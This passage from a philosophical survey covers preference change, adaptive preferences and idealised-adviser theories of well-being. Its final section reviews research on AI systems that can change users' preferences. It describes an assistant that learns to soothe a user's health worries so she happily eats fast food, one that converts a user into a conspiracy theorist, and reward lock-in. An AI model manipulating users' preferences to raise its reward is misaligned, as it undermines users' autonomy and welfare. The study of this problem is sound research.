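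Randell argues that the risk of personal change can matter in the same way. A new teacher may become as jaded as her colleagues and stop caring about the students who drew her to the job. If she keeps her ideals, she can be proud of this in a way she couldn't be if they had never been in danger. Measuring the value of teaching by comparing a gamble with a guaranteed outcome would miss the part of its value that depends on risk.

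A defender of the weighted rule could include the risk in the outcome by describing it as keeping her ideals when she might have lost them. But the method would have to offer her this outcome for certain, and it is hard to see how she could be guaranteed to escape a real danger. Pettigrew has another reply, because he regards gambles as a fallible way to detect how strongly people value things, much as a thermometer can misread the temperature. On that view, Randell's argument doesn't refute the weighted rule itself, but it does make the numbers less reliable in the choices for which Pettigrew designed the rule.

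### How much guidance does the rule give?

In her largely admiring *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves*, Burri (2022) argues that the book offers limited practical help because so much depends on the weights. Her main example is Fernando, who now wants to commit a tenth of his pension to charity but won't want to once he retires. Suppose he now values committing the money at 8 and keeping it at 4, and his retired self will value these at 3 and 9. He should commit it only if his retired self gets less than 2/5 of the weight. The requirements of rationality that Pettigrew defends don't settle whether his retired self should get less than that.

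Pettigrew's suggestion that people favour selves with similar values does support committing the money. Burri tests this with the case of Fernanda, whose values change in the opposite direction. She now wants to spend a tenth of her retirement savings on quirky portraits, but will want to give the money to charity once she retires. By the same reasoning, if she has to make a binding choice today, she should choose the portraits. Burri thinks it at least reasonable to argue that her retired self's values are morally better and should therefore get more weight.

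The rule allows this too, because Pettigrew doesn't claim to have listed everything that could affect the weights. It is therefore compatible with either decision and doesn't show which is right. Burri still recommends the book to people who want practical guidance, because she doubts that any work in decision theory could do much better.

The verdict on addiction is incomplete for the same reason. The rule would allow a person to give her addicted self almost no weight because a drug produced that self's preferences, but it would also allow Aneri to dismiss her police self because a job produced that self's preferences. Treating the two cases differently requires a separate account of which influences on a person's preferences make those preferences count for less.

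## When does the way a preference was formed disqualify it?

Philosophers who study such influences often begin with the fable of a hungry fox who can't reach the ripe grapes on a vine and decides that they are sour and he doesn't want them. In *Sour Grapes*, Elster (1983) named this process adaptive preference formation. An adaptive preference is one that a person has because of the options she lacks or the conditions she must live with.

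Elster used the fable of the fox and the grapes against utilitarians who judge social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. By that standard, the fox loses nothing when he is kept from the grapes, because he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he can't have them, so his indifference hardly justifies keeping them from him. And if people adapted completely to whatever they got, every arrangement would satisfy them, so their wants couldn't help anyone choose between arrangements. A single person has the same difficulty with a self-reinforcing choice, because they will come to prefer whichever option they take.

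### Adapting without knowing it

Elster accepts some kinds of adaptation. Someone who realises she can't have something may deliberately train herself to want what she can get, as Stoics and Buddhists recommend. Elster calls this character planning and thinks it is compatible with autonomy. The fox's preference, by contrast, changed without his awareness.

*Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn 2011) shows that the difference is hard to state exactly. It can't simply be that character planning is conscious, because people become hungry or sleepy without deciding to, and nobody thinks this threatens their autonomy. It also can't be that character planning is guided by a second-order preference. The philosopher Marilyn Friedman imagined a wife whose upbringing has taught her to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she also wants to be free of disobedient desires.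 If her wish to be obedient changes what she wants, a second-order preference has reshaped a first-order one, yet she seems less autonomous than before.

For Colburn, autonomy means deciding for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly. To decide for herself, a person must be disposed to judge her aims valuable if she reflects on them, and her reflection must be independent. Covert influence destroys this independence. An influence is covert if it can explain a preference only as long as the person doesn't know about it.

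Colburn borrows an example in which a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film. The audience want ice cream at the interval and think they just like the taste. If they found out about the frames, they might reject the desire or find their own reasons for keeping it. Either way, the frames would no longer explain a preference they sincerely held. Similarly, the fox can't go on believing that the grapes are sour once he sees that he believes it only because he can't reach them. By contrast, a fox who set out to acquire a taste for lower-hanging fruit could know exactly what he was doing.

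This condition doesn't require people to examine everything they want. Colburn describes a gifted pianist who becomes a geneticist and never consciously weighs music against curing cancer. She meets the condition because she could have explained her choice if someone had asked.

In *Colburn on Covert Influences*, Bruckner (2011) replies that Colburn hasn't shown that anything is wrong with preferences acquired in this way. The reply is somewhat persuasive about well-being, because the ice cream may be delicious and the audience may be better off for having wanted it. But Colburn's argument is about autonomy, and he accepts that it won't persuade anyone who understands autonomy differently or doesn't value it.

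### When deprived people are content

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum distrust some people's contentment for a more practical reason. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (Begon 2015) recounts Sen's best-known evidence, from India in 1944, after the Bengal famine. Widows suffered more malnutrition and related illness than widowers, yet only 2.5 per cent of the widows described their health as ill or indifferent, compared with 48.5 per cent of the widowers. Sen's explanation is that the women had learned to expect very little. A government that allocated healthcare by how dissatisfied people were would have put the men first.

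Sen and Nussbaum therefore assess people's lives by their capabilities, meaning what they are really able to do and be, such as being well nourished or safe from violence. A person who lacks one of the most important capabilities has a claim to it even if she is content without it.

In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, Nussbaum describes Vasanti, an Indian woman who stayed for years in an abusive marriage. She thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also part of a woman's lot. After she left, she came to believe firmly in her right to bodily integrity, and she now helps other women report violence to the police.

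Some critics doubt that such women ever had defective preferences. Vasanti may always have preferred a marriage without violence to her own, and stayed only because she thought she had no better option. In that case, she would not have endorsed her marriage if asked to compare it with a safe one. This explanation fits the widows less well, because many of them apparently didn't think their health was poor.

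Their contentment need not have been irrational, though. The philosopher Serene Khader points out that a widow who goes hungry to feed her children may care more about them than about herself, or may expect them to look after her later. Begon concludes that calling a preference "adaptive" can mean either that it is a poor guide to what is good for the person who has it or that it is a poor guide to what others owe her. The widow may understand her own interests well, but her willingness to go without food doesn't entitle a government to give her less.

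### Three tests for a defective preference

Nussbaum rejects Elster's view that the process that forms a preference is what matters. Adults who once dreamed of being the world's best opera singer usually lose the ambition without deciding to, and this is often a good thing. A better process also doesn't guarantee a better preference. SEWA, an Indian organisation of self-employed women, made videos to show women what they could do with their lives. Nussbaum doubts that anyone would have called it progress if the videos had persuaded women to hide indoors all day. She thinks a change of preference is a problem only if the person ends up preferring something they shouldn't.

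Khader also considers what a person prefers, but adds conditions about the person's circumstances. She considers a preference adaptive in the troubling sense if it is incompatible with basic flourishing, the person formed it in conditions that made flourishing difficult, and the person would probably give it up in better conditions.

One can therefore look for a defect in a preference's history, in the person's autonomy, or in what she prefers. The table applies these tests to three people who approve of lives that changed them: a contented addict, someone who has adapted to an eighty-hour job, and someone who moved to a new city because of her partner's work and has grown to like it.

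| Test | Contented addict | Adapted overworker | Newcomer to the city |
|---|---|---|---|
| History: does the preference depend on an influence she can't see? | No, if she knows what the drug did and still approves | Yes, if she scorns free weekends only because she never has one | Yes, if she runs down her old city only because she can't go back |
| Autonomy: would she endorse the preference on reflection? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
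| Content: is what she prefers bad for her? | Yes | Yes, if it ruins her health or closest relationships | No |

The history test can disqualify the newcomer's harmless change of heart and allow the addict's preference, provided the addict sees her situation clearly. It also depends on facts that are hard to establish. The overworker may say she loves her work for its own sake, and neither she nor her friends may be able to tell whether this is true. Reflective endorsement alone disqualifies none of the three preferences. Adding Colburn's independence condition would make the endorsement test stricter, but only by bringing back the question about hidden influences.

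Judging preferences by their content gives the answers most people would expect. Khader's version fits the overworker less well, because she turned down a good job with time for her family and so didn't form her preference in deprivation. But any test based on content needs an account of what is good for people. Someone who has such an account can apply it directly to the addict's life, without asking whether any version of the addict would approve.

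Nussbaum hopes to base her account on wide agreement among people from different cultures. Begon notes that this may be circular, since only people with reliable preferences are supposed to have a say, and their preferences may count as reliable because they value the items on Nussbaum's list.

### In defence of adapting

Bruckner thinks philosophers have dismissed too many adaptive preferences as sour grapes. He holds that many are fully rational and worth acting on, and that the person's own appraisal on reflection can distinguish these from the rest. He admits that the kind of reflection needs a fuller description. Not just any reflection is enough, because people can endorse preferences that contradict one another, but requiring full information would be too demanding. His view explains why the newcomer may trust her affection for the city. It also seems to imply that Frankfurt's willing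 addict may trust his craving, because he endorses it wholeheartedly.

The most heated dispute about adaptive preferences concerns disability. In *Precis of The Minority Body*, a summary of her 2016 book, Barnes argues that physical disability doesn't by itself make a person's life better or worse, though it may do so in combination with other things. She relies heavily on testimony from disabled people who say they value being disabled. Critics answer that these people have merely adapted to having fewer options.

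In their review of *The Minority Body*, Campbell and Stramondo set out three replies from Barnes. First, if having fewer options made contentment suspect, we would also have to distrust men who are content to be men, since they can't become pregnant. Second, Barnes argues that her critics beg the question. On Sen and Nussbaum's account, an adaptive preference must be for something worse than the alternatives, so calling disabled people's preferences adaptive assumes that being disabled is worse, which is the point in dispute. Third, disbelieving people because they belong to a stigmatised group is what the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls testimonial injustice.

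Campbell and Stramondo accept that critics beg the question if they assume that disabled people's preferences are adaptive. But they think Barnes may also beg the question, by assuming that these preferences aren't adaptive. If so, disabled people's testimony wouldn't help either side.

Marsh (2019), in *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ... " Reasoning?*, considers a related argument from Barnes, who warns that if critics can explain away disabled people's testimony as adaptation, others could do the same to gay people and women who say they are happy as they are. Marsh replies that a sceptic can deny that being gay or female is inherently worse, and can limit her suspicion of adaptation to cases where she believes people are worse off. The sceptic's position won't persuade anyone who disagrees with her, but it may still be reasonable for her to hold it.

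Marsh also distinguishes between valuing one's disability and claiming that it doesn't make one worse off. He imagines Anita, who has been deaf from birth and is glad to be deaf. She knows much better than a stranger whether she likes her life, but she can't know from experience how happy she would have been if she could hear. In the notation of the attitude grid, she is an authority on U_Deaf(Deaf) and U_Deaf(Hearing), but not on U_Hearing(Hearing). Similarly, a hearing person who is sure he would be less happy deaf can't know this from experience. Disabled people also disagree with one another. Marsh quotes the philosopher Eric Steinhart, who says that his own disabilities would not be good in any sense even if all the stigma disappeared.

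Marsh nevertheless wants people to trust such testimony more than they do. Everyone adapts to illness, loss and disappointment, and most people are biased towards optimism. A sceptic who dismisses a disabled person's happiness as mere adaptation should therefore be just as suspicious of her own happiness. Marsh adds that a sceptic who is wrong may cause pain and show serious disrespect, which is a further reason to listen.

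Barnes's objection is strong against anyone who uses adaptation to prove that disabled people are badly off. It is much weaker against Sen, because there was evidence of the widows' malnutrition that didn't depend on how they felt about their health. Stramondo (2021) reaches a similarly limited conclusion in *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability*, arguing that neither the autonomy test nor the well-being test supports a blanket claim that disabled people misjudge their own lives.

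### Approving of an influence afterwards

A person whose values change may endorse a preference at one time but not at another. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) asks when she must endorse it for it to count as autonomous. If she need only endorse it while she has it, a contented addict's preferences count as autonomous. If she must have endorsed it beforehand, many parents' preferences don't, because the parents didn't endorse them before they had children. Pettigrew offers no solution.

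He also asks whether autonomy belongs to a whole person or to each of her successive selves. A gambler might tell a casino not to let her play beyond a certain point. Many philosophers think that removing a person's options reduces her autonomy, so she seems to have reduced the autonomy of her later self, who will want to keep playing. But if autonomy belongs to the whole person, she may be directing her own life. The Russian nobleman's document raises the same question over a span of decades.

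The difficulty is most serious when someone else causes the change. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defend nudges, which steer people's choices without removing any options. A government might list the flu vaccine first because people tend to choose the first option. Thaler and Sunstein propose that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Pettigrew takes this to mean that a nudge respects a person's autonomy if she is happy with both her decision and the influence on it once she understands how it worked. This is a version of the endorsement test for public policy.

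To show what is wrong with this test, Pettigrew develops a problem that Paul and Sunstein raised. He imagines that he is firmly against adopting a child because he values his friends and his work at an evening club for disabled adults. His government wears him down with subliminal messages and emotional blackmail until he agrees to adopt. He comes to love the child more than anything. When he learns what the government did, he says he is glad, because otherwise he wouldn't be raising this child. The campaign therefore passes the test, although it seems plainly incompatible with his autonomy.

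### Would a history condition repair the endorsement test?

Ignoring any approval that results from covert influence isn't enough to repair the test in Pettigrew's case. Once the father knows about the campaign, he can still explain his gladness by pointing to the child he loves, so his gladness doesn't depend on anything staying hidden. The covert influence was on his decision to adopt. The condition against covert influence must therefore apply to the original choice as well as to the later approval. It would then count against what the government did without implying that anything is wrong with his love.

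This stronger condition still allows a person to manipulate herself openly. Someone who takes Heathwood's complacency pill knows what it will do, and someone who takes an addictive drug may know this too. Colburn even allows that a person who fails to change her own wants could get an expert in covert persuasion to do it for her. He counts this as character planning, because the decision to seek help isn't covert.

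A stricter condition would accept a new preference only if the person acquired it by responding to reasons. It would exclude the pill and the drug, but probably parental love too, since people don't usually come to love a baby by considering arguments for it. It would also exclude much of what children learn. A girl who grows up playing the violin will later judge her musical education by standards she acquired from it, many of them before she could question them.

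Requiring consent beforehand would wrongly disqualify preferences that small children acquire through schooling, because they don't consent to it. It would also wrongly accept the preferences of an adult who agreed to try heroin knowing that she might become addicted and stop minding.

A more promising test is whether the process left the person able to recognise a mistake. A good education passes, since a pupil who learns to think critically can criticise her own school. Indoctrination fails, and it seems right to discount the approval it produces. Parents can pass too, like the woman in Harman's example who loves the child she had in her teens and can still see that she should have waited. Many addicts would fail because the drug has clouded their judgment. But the clear-sighted addict, who sees everything she has lost and no longer minds, may pass. We could also require that the person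 be able to act on a change of mind, which Frankfurt's willing addict can't do because his craving is irresistible. However, a devoted mother might be just as unable to leave her child, and hardly anyone would discount her love for that reason.

The history of a preference is more useful for deciding how strong someone's approval is as evidence. The newcomer's affection for the city is some evidence that it suits her if she would probably not have come to like a city that didn't. If a drug makes everyone who takes it approve of taking it, their approval is no evidence that taking it was a good decision. Similarly, if a mother would have loved her child whenever it was born, her gladness may be no evidence that she chose the right time to have a child.

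Used this way, the condition discounts the mother's approval of her choice as well as the addict's, without treating the mother's love as defective. Other evidence, such as what has happened to each woman's health, friendships and freedom to do other things, can then distinguish the two lives. But this evidence is relevant only if those things affect how well a person's life goes even after she has stopped caring about them.

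## Does it help to ask a better-informed version of oneself?

A contented addict may have stopped caring about her health partly because she doesn't know what the drug is doing to it. Many philosophers would therefore judge her life by what an idealised self, a version of her who knew the facts and reasoned without error, would want for her. Her health can then matter even though she no longer cares about it, as long as her idealised self still would. This approach also doesn't require a list of things that are good for everybody.

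The proposal starts from the observation that people often want things by mistake. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart but doesn't know that they are incompatible, so getting what she wants would do her no good. People can also be mistaken in not wanting something, like someone who has no desire for pineapple but would love it if he tried it.

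### Informed desires and informed advisers

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed testing a desire by confronting it with the relevant facts, repeatedly and as vividly as possible. He called this "cognitive psychotherapy", although it needs no therapist and relies only on information, not praise, blame or pressure. He called a desire rational if it would survive the process and irrational if it would fade. For example, a man who has avoided dogs since one bit him as a child might lose his fear if he often pictured how most dogs behave. The repetition matters because people can know a fact without it affecting what they want. A smoker may know the figures on lung cancer but never think of them while lighting a cigarette.

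In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Piper objects that the test is retrospective, because it mainly examines desires a person already has. This seriously limits its use for choices that create new desires. Someone about to try heroin can examine her curiosity, but not a craving she doesn't yet have.

Peter Railton's version treats the idealised self as an adviser. This avoids a problem that crazy88 and a co-author explain in a LessWrong article. Someone who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of her would not want to, because she would already know. Railton imagines giving a person, A, full information and perfect powers of imagination, which turns A into A+. He then asks what A+ would want A to want, a question quoted in Metapsychology's review of his essays, *Facts, Values, and Norms*.

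Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, retells Railton's example of Lonnie, who feels ill and wants milk. The idealised Lonnie knows that clear liquids would help, so he wants the actual Lonnie to want them. On Railton's account, clear liquids are therefore good for Lonnie even though he doesn't want them. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, hopes to base value on natural facts of this kind, and he doesn't expect one kind of life to suit everyone.

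In essays from 1990, before he rejected desire-based theories, Richard Arneson identified a person's welfare with the satisfaction of her ideally considered preferences. Voorhoeve explains in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare* that these are what she would prefer for herself after deliberating calmly and at length, with all the pertinent information and no mistakes in reasoning. Arneson wanted a measure of welfare that a state could use without taking sides about how to live. He compared the good to an "empty basket" that each person fills with her own considered evaluations.

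### What happens to the addict's approval

All these proposals reject an addict's approval of her addiction when it depends on a mistake. Suppose she values life on the drug at 12 if she stays healthy and at −30 if it ruins her health, and values getting sober at 2. She thinks the drug is harmless, so she prefers to go on taking it. In fact it has a 40 per cent chance of ruining her health. Her idealised self would use the real odds, value continued addiction at (0.6 × 12) + (0.4 × −30) = −4.8, and so want her to stop.

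An addict who understands what the drug does presents a harder problem. Suppose she knows about the 40 per cent risk but cares so little about her health that she would still value her life at 8 if she lost her health. Continued addiction is then worth (0.6 × 12) + (0.4 × 8) = 10.4 to her, far more than getting sober. Her idealised self has no mistake to correct, and if her craving would survive any number of vivid reminders, it also passes Brandt's test.

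Being well informed doesn't settle which self should give the advice, because the person she was before she took the drug and the person she became can both have all the facts. A defender could choose a fully informed version of the earlier self, who might still have dreaded this life, but that choice would need some other justification.

Railton also thinks that people's wants tend to move towards what is good for them through trial and error. Lonnie might happen to drink a clear liquid, feel better and want it the next time he is ill. This is plausible for drinks, but a drug can also reward the person who tries it, and someone who learned in the same way from her first few doses would come to want more.

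### Why listen to the informed self?

David Enoch asked in "Why Idealize?" (2005) why anyone who thinks desires create value should want to improve those desires before using them to determine what is valuable. Replacing a watch's battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, there would be no reason to repair the watch. Similarly, improving a person's desires seems sensible only if there is already a correct answer for them to match, and people who think desires create value deny that there is one.

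Sobel replies that the idealised self does have something to get right, which is what the options are like. To test which ice cream a person likes best, someone might have her clear her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time and vary the order. The tester doesn't need an opinion about which flavour she ought to like best. A desire based on a false picture of something is, in a sense, not a desire for that thing. The woman who wants to marry her sweetheart, for example, really wants a marriage he can't give her.

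This is a good answer to Enoch, but it justifies only giving the adviser an accurate view of the options. It doesn't explain why she should also be calm or empathetic, or have any other quality that would change what she cares about.

Connie Rosati's first objection is that people may have no reason to care what such an adviser wants. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, gives the example of someone who freely points out her friends' faults. To understand fully how this hurts them, her adviser would have to feel empathy. But if she has none herself, the wishes of an empathetic adviser may mean no more to her than a chocolate lover's wishes do to someone who hates chocolate.

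Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals are among her motivations, so if the tactless friend would like to be kinder, she already has some reason to listen. Sobel points out that visitors ask locals where to eat, although the advice may give them desires they didn't have before. But visitors ask people whose tastes they expect to resemble their own, so the comparison doesn't fit an adviser whose values have changed, who is more like one of Paul's vampires.

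Railton's adviser might also be unable to explain her advice. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that the adviser can't want a person to have a desire that would be irrational for that person. The person must have some rational way to acquire the desire, so what the adviser can reasonably recommend depends on what she could reliably convey. If she knows only from experience that a life is wonderful, she may have little to offer someone who can't imagine that life.

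### Can one mind know what every life is like?

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) also made one of the best-known cases against the view he defends. He argues that relying on fully informed preferences is unworkable because some lives can be evaluated only by someone who has experienced them, and living one life can make it impossible to experience another without bias. Bykvist's philosopher, for example, needs an adviser who knows both how absorbing a fiddler finds a Swedish folk tune and how tedious a lecturer finds it.

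If the adviser lives the possible lives one after another, the earlier ones will affect how she experiences the later ones. Sobel's example is a first kiss. Once she has had one, she can no longer find out what any later kiss would have been like as her first.

Instead, she might forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel objects that remembering a life from a completely different point of view may be very unlike living it, so she might no longer appreciate what had made it good. He adds that the process might drive her mad. Specifying that she stays sane wouldn't necessarily help, because perhaps nobody similar enough to the original person could stay sane through it.

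Even a sane adviser could be biased. Having known far better lives, she might see her ordinary self much as we would see ourselves after a severe brain injury, and decide that that self would be better off dead. Her views might also change over time, so that she came to disagree with her earlier advice.

Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, doubts that the idea of such an adviser is coherent. Norlin explains her argument with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of resolute obtuseness. Each life would develop some sensibilities and stifle others, whereas a person's tastes would be the same whether she ate liquorice ice cream or peach. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so adaptable that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference. Norlin thinks this shows how hard the adviser is to imagine,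 but doesn't prove that she is impossible.

Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's deeper point that the limitations we remove when we imagine an idealised self help shape our capacity to value things as we do. A person may treasure her marriage partly because she has only one life to share. Someone who remembered a thousand marriages might know more about marriage but care less about any one of them.

The simplest reply is to require less information. Norlin suggests an adviser who knows everything the person is capable of knowing, and thinks Rosati might accept this. Brandt's test uses only the information available at the time. But Don Loeb objects that if the relevant facts are limited to the science of a person's day, what is good for her depends implausibly on when she lives.

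Another reply is to accept that the adviser may make mistakes. Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, an outline of the dispute, argues that Sobel's objections succeed only if the adviser must never err, and that this is an unreasonable demand on any judge. It describes Stephen Campbell's proposal to compare lives in pairs and accept a rough ranking, as people do with flavours of ice cream. It also reports Anton Tupa's view that an adviser could assess a life from facts about it without adopting its point of view.

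These replies work well if the idealised self is only a guide. People can learn that burnout is bad without burning out themselves, and an adviser who was usually right would be worth consulting. The replies are weaker if her preferences are supposed to define what is good for someone, because there is then no independent standard by which she could be roughly right. crazy88 and the co-author use this distinction to defend a related proposal for AI, coherent extrapolated volition, which they treat as a way of finding out what people value. They suggest simulating many versions of a person, developed along different paths, and letting them vote and trade like members of a parliament. This would give disagreeing advisers a way to reach a decision, but somebody would still have to choose which versions took part. A random selection could lead to what the article calls "a vote by the mad" if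 most of the simulated versions had gone mad.

### When everyone has the facts

If an idealised self could know every possible life, a person's possible selves might agree. Bykvist considers what would happen in the marriage case if the unmarried self learned that she would dislike being married. She might then see no point in marrying and prefer to stay single. Her married self would prefer that too, so the conflict would be gone.

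This works only if her desire to marry was conditional on its lasting, like the diner's wish for dessert in Bricker's example. If she thinks marriage is sacred, learning that she would stop caring gives her another reason to worry about her future self, but no reason to give up the ideal. Bykvist concludes that full information removes some conflicts but leaves those that come from personal ideals. Many people's horror of addiction is similar. They don't want to become addicts even if they would be content, so learning that they would be doesn't change their minds.

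Voorhoeve finds a similar conflict in Arneson's version. Paul has an artist's values. He can go to art school and become a struggling artist, or go to business school, where he will acquire a banker's values and begin a successful career. On a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), Paul gives the struggling artist's life 0.8 and the banker's 0.3. But if he became the banker, he would give that life a 1. Both selves have deliberated perfectly, and Voorhoeve assumes that the change involved no coercion and no damage to Paul's reasoning.

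Using the figure of 0.3 ignores how Paul would come to see his own interests, but using 1 ignores his present interest in what kind of person he becomes. Voorhoeve therefore suggests measuring welfare by a list of goods that people with many different values recognise. This would mean giving up Arneson's hope of measuring welfare without specifying such a list.

One could guarantee agreement by defining the idealised self as someone who knows all the facts about value and cares only about what is objectively desirable. Bykvist calls such idealised desires an "idle wheel". What is good for a person would simply be what is objectively desirable in her life, so consulting her idealised self would add nothing. It also wouldn't help her choose between equally desirable lives. If Oxford and Sweden were equally good, the idealised self would be indifferent, but the philosopher had hoped her preferences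 would break the tie.

### Choosing among advisers

The same starting self could also produce different advisers. An adviser who learned about music first might judge philosophy by a musician's standards, while one who learned about philosophy first might do the reverse. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks such differences could remain even after each adviser had learned everything. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) explains his doubts about a view he had been inclined to accept, that what he should value depends on what an idealised version of him would value.

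He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. Afterwards he would think it had enlightened him, but now he thinks it would brainwash him. Should his idealised self have read it? Carlsmith asks the same question about a machine that produces bliss, whose users come to regard time in it as the highest good. They may have discovered something valuable, or they may have acquired an addiction that they endorse.

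Full information can't settle these questions, because the dispute is about which experiences improve a person's judgment and which corrupt it. Carlsmith considers letting people's present attitudes decide, but those attitudes may conflict, and someone may favour a bad way of improving herself. Asking her idealised self how to idealise her would be circular, because the answer would depend on how she had already been idealised. A brainwashed person, for example, might approve of the brainwashing.

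Adding more checks doesn't end the problem. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself thinking for a thousand years, with another ten copies approving every step. He can still ask why there shouldn't be a hundred copies, or further copies to check the checkers.

He allows that different processes might lead to the same values, or at least to values that overlap a great deal. He is confident that none of his remotely plausible idealised selves would devote his resources to torturing cats or eating bricks, so doing either would be a mistake for him. This is a reasonable defence of consulting idealised selves in clear cases, but two of them might still disagree about whether a quiet life is better than an ambitious one.

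Carlsmith himself thinks a person must decide how far to defer to each possible adviser. One of his friends was distressed that his idealised self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith replies that the friend could reject that self. On his view, people partly create their standards by making such choices, and they must make them throughout reflection as well as at the end. He admits that he hasn't fully worked out how these choices can avoid being arbitrary.

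He argues persuasively that people have to choose some standard, since even someone who always obeyed her idealised self would have to choose which version of that self to obey. But she makes that choice with the values she has now. The view is therefore closer to the present-aim theory than it first appears, and a person with narrow or callous values could use them to dismiss any adviser who might have corrected her.

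### Correcting the facts about a job

An informed adviser would be useful for many choices without settling any of this. The newcomer considering an eighty-hour job has heard only from people who stayed. She may not know how many of her predecessors burnt out, how long they took to recover or what happened to their marriages. If she expects to thrive and would hate to lose her health or her friends, learning this could change her decision without changing anything she values. The same information could help her in her third year, when she is enjoying the job and thinks she will never collapse.

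Suppose her third-year self learns everything her recovered self knows, including what burnout feels like. Her rating of the eighty-hour job might fall from 9 to 6, but she might still prefer it to the job with family time, which she rates at 3, because she thinks the achievement is worth the suffering. Her recovered self agrees about what she achieved and how much she suffered for it, but rates the eighty-hour job at −6 and the other job at 7. The two selves now agree on the facts and disagree only about how much success is worth.

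## How should AI systems that learn preferences treat preferences they can change?

An AI assistant that advised this worker would have to rely on the values of one self or the other, and its advice could also affect which self she became. Designers of such assistants often use value learning, in which the system tries to infer what people want, perhaps from clicks, ratings or conversations, and act on it. If the system's reward depends on how satisfied people are, it can earn that reward by giving them what they want or by making them want something easier to provide.

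Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Its designers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it scored better in training by soothing her worries about health than by urging her to eat well. So it soothes her, and she ends up eating fast food without guilt, truly satisfied. She now endorses what the assistant did, though it would have horrified her at the start. This can happen even if nobody designs the assistant to manipulate her, because training reinforces whatever earns a high score.

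### A model in which the person can change

AI researchers usually describe a system's task as a Markov decision process. At each step the system takes an action, the world changes, and a reward function scores the result. The system looks for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest total score. The reward function stays the same throughout. Carroll and colleagues let it change, in what they call a dynamic reward Markov decision process. It has five parts:

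- S, the possible states of the outside world
- Θ, the person's possible cognitive states, which include anything that affects her evaluations, such as her preferences, beliefs and moods
- A, the actions the system can take
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that the world and the person will next be in states s′ and θ′ if they are now in s and θ and the system takes action a
- R_θ, the reward function of a person in cognitive state θ, which scores each step

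An action can therefore change both the world and the person doing the scoring. Cognitive states include beliefs as well as preferences in the sense used so far, so a person's scores may change only because her beliefs have. Carroll and colleagues group the two together because existing methods for learning what people want can't reliably separate them.

A problem is called normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. The designers must then decide which reward functions to use to score each step, because the model doesn't specify which to use.

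### Four ways to score the same three days

Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his ordinary state. In his ordinary state, Bob gives 10 to a step without conspiracy theories and −100 to a step with them. As a conspiracy theorist, he gives −100 to a step without them and 100 to a step with them.

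Suppose that Bob starts in his ordinary state and each step lasts a day. The totals for three days depend on whose preferences score them:

| Preferences used to score each day | No conspiracy theories | Conspiracy theories every day |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's initial preferences | 30 | −300 |
| Those he has that day | 30 | 100 |
| His final preferences | 30 | 300 |
| Those he would have had without the system | 30 | −300 |

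The 100 in the second row is −100 + 100 + 100, because Bob hates the first day and enjoys the other two. Judged by his final preferences, each day scores 100, including the one he hated.

Philosophers have given versions of these answers for a single person's choices. Scoring by initial preferences resembles the present-aim theory. Scoring each day by that day's preferences resembles the proposal to add up how well Aneri's police career would suit her at each moment. Scoring by final preferences gives the same result here as the diagonal rule, since it compares the converted Bob's score of 300 for his three days with the ordinary Bob's score of 30 for his. The choice is self-reinforcing, so whichever option the system picks will also pass a test of Bob's endorsement.

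The first and last rows match only because Bob would have stayed ordinary if left alone. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, his initial preferences favour showing him the theories every day, for a total of 300. Without the system he would have recovered after the first day, so the last method scores only that day by a conspiracy theorist's preferences. Its best plan is to show him the theories once and then stop, for a total of 100 + 10 + 10 = 120. (He would spend the second day wanting more of them, but this method ignores that.)

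Judging an AI system by the preferences people would have developed without its influence allows for people changing their minds, but it assumes that those preferences would have developed well. A person whose habits of thought would have stayed unhealthy without a therapy chatbot may want the chatbot to improve them.

Carroll and colleagues then change the story but keep the numbers the same. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores being left alone 10 and a nudge −100. Once energised, she scores being left alone −100 and a nudge 100, even when she is judging what happens while she is tired. Many people would want the system to nudge Diana but not to convert Bob, though some would find the nudges paternalistic. A rule based only on the numbers must therefore treat the two cases alike.

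### Reward lock-in

If a system scores outcomes by people's initial preferences, it gains nothing by giving them new preferences that are easier to satisfy, but it may also prevent changes that would be good for them. If Bob was a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it will keep him one, and if he recovered by chance, it would convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, adapting a term that other writers use for the values of whole societies. Learning Bob's preferences again every few months might not help, because he would still be a conspiracy theorist and would give the same answers.

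A therapy chatbot could do something similar. Suppose it learns what Charlie wants while he still approves of his unhealthy patterns of thought. It may encourage those patterns, even if he would soon have begun to question them.

A system that serves a person's initial preferences can also change that person. In an example adapted from Parfit's youthful wish to write poems, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would be unhappy as one. Such a system will push him to become a poet. He will come to hate it, scoring each step −10, but the system will keep encouraging him because his younger self would have wanted it to.

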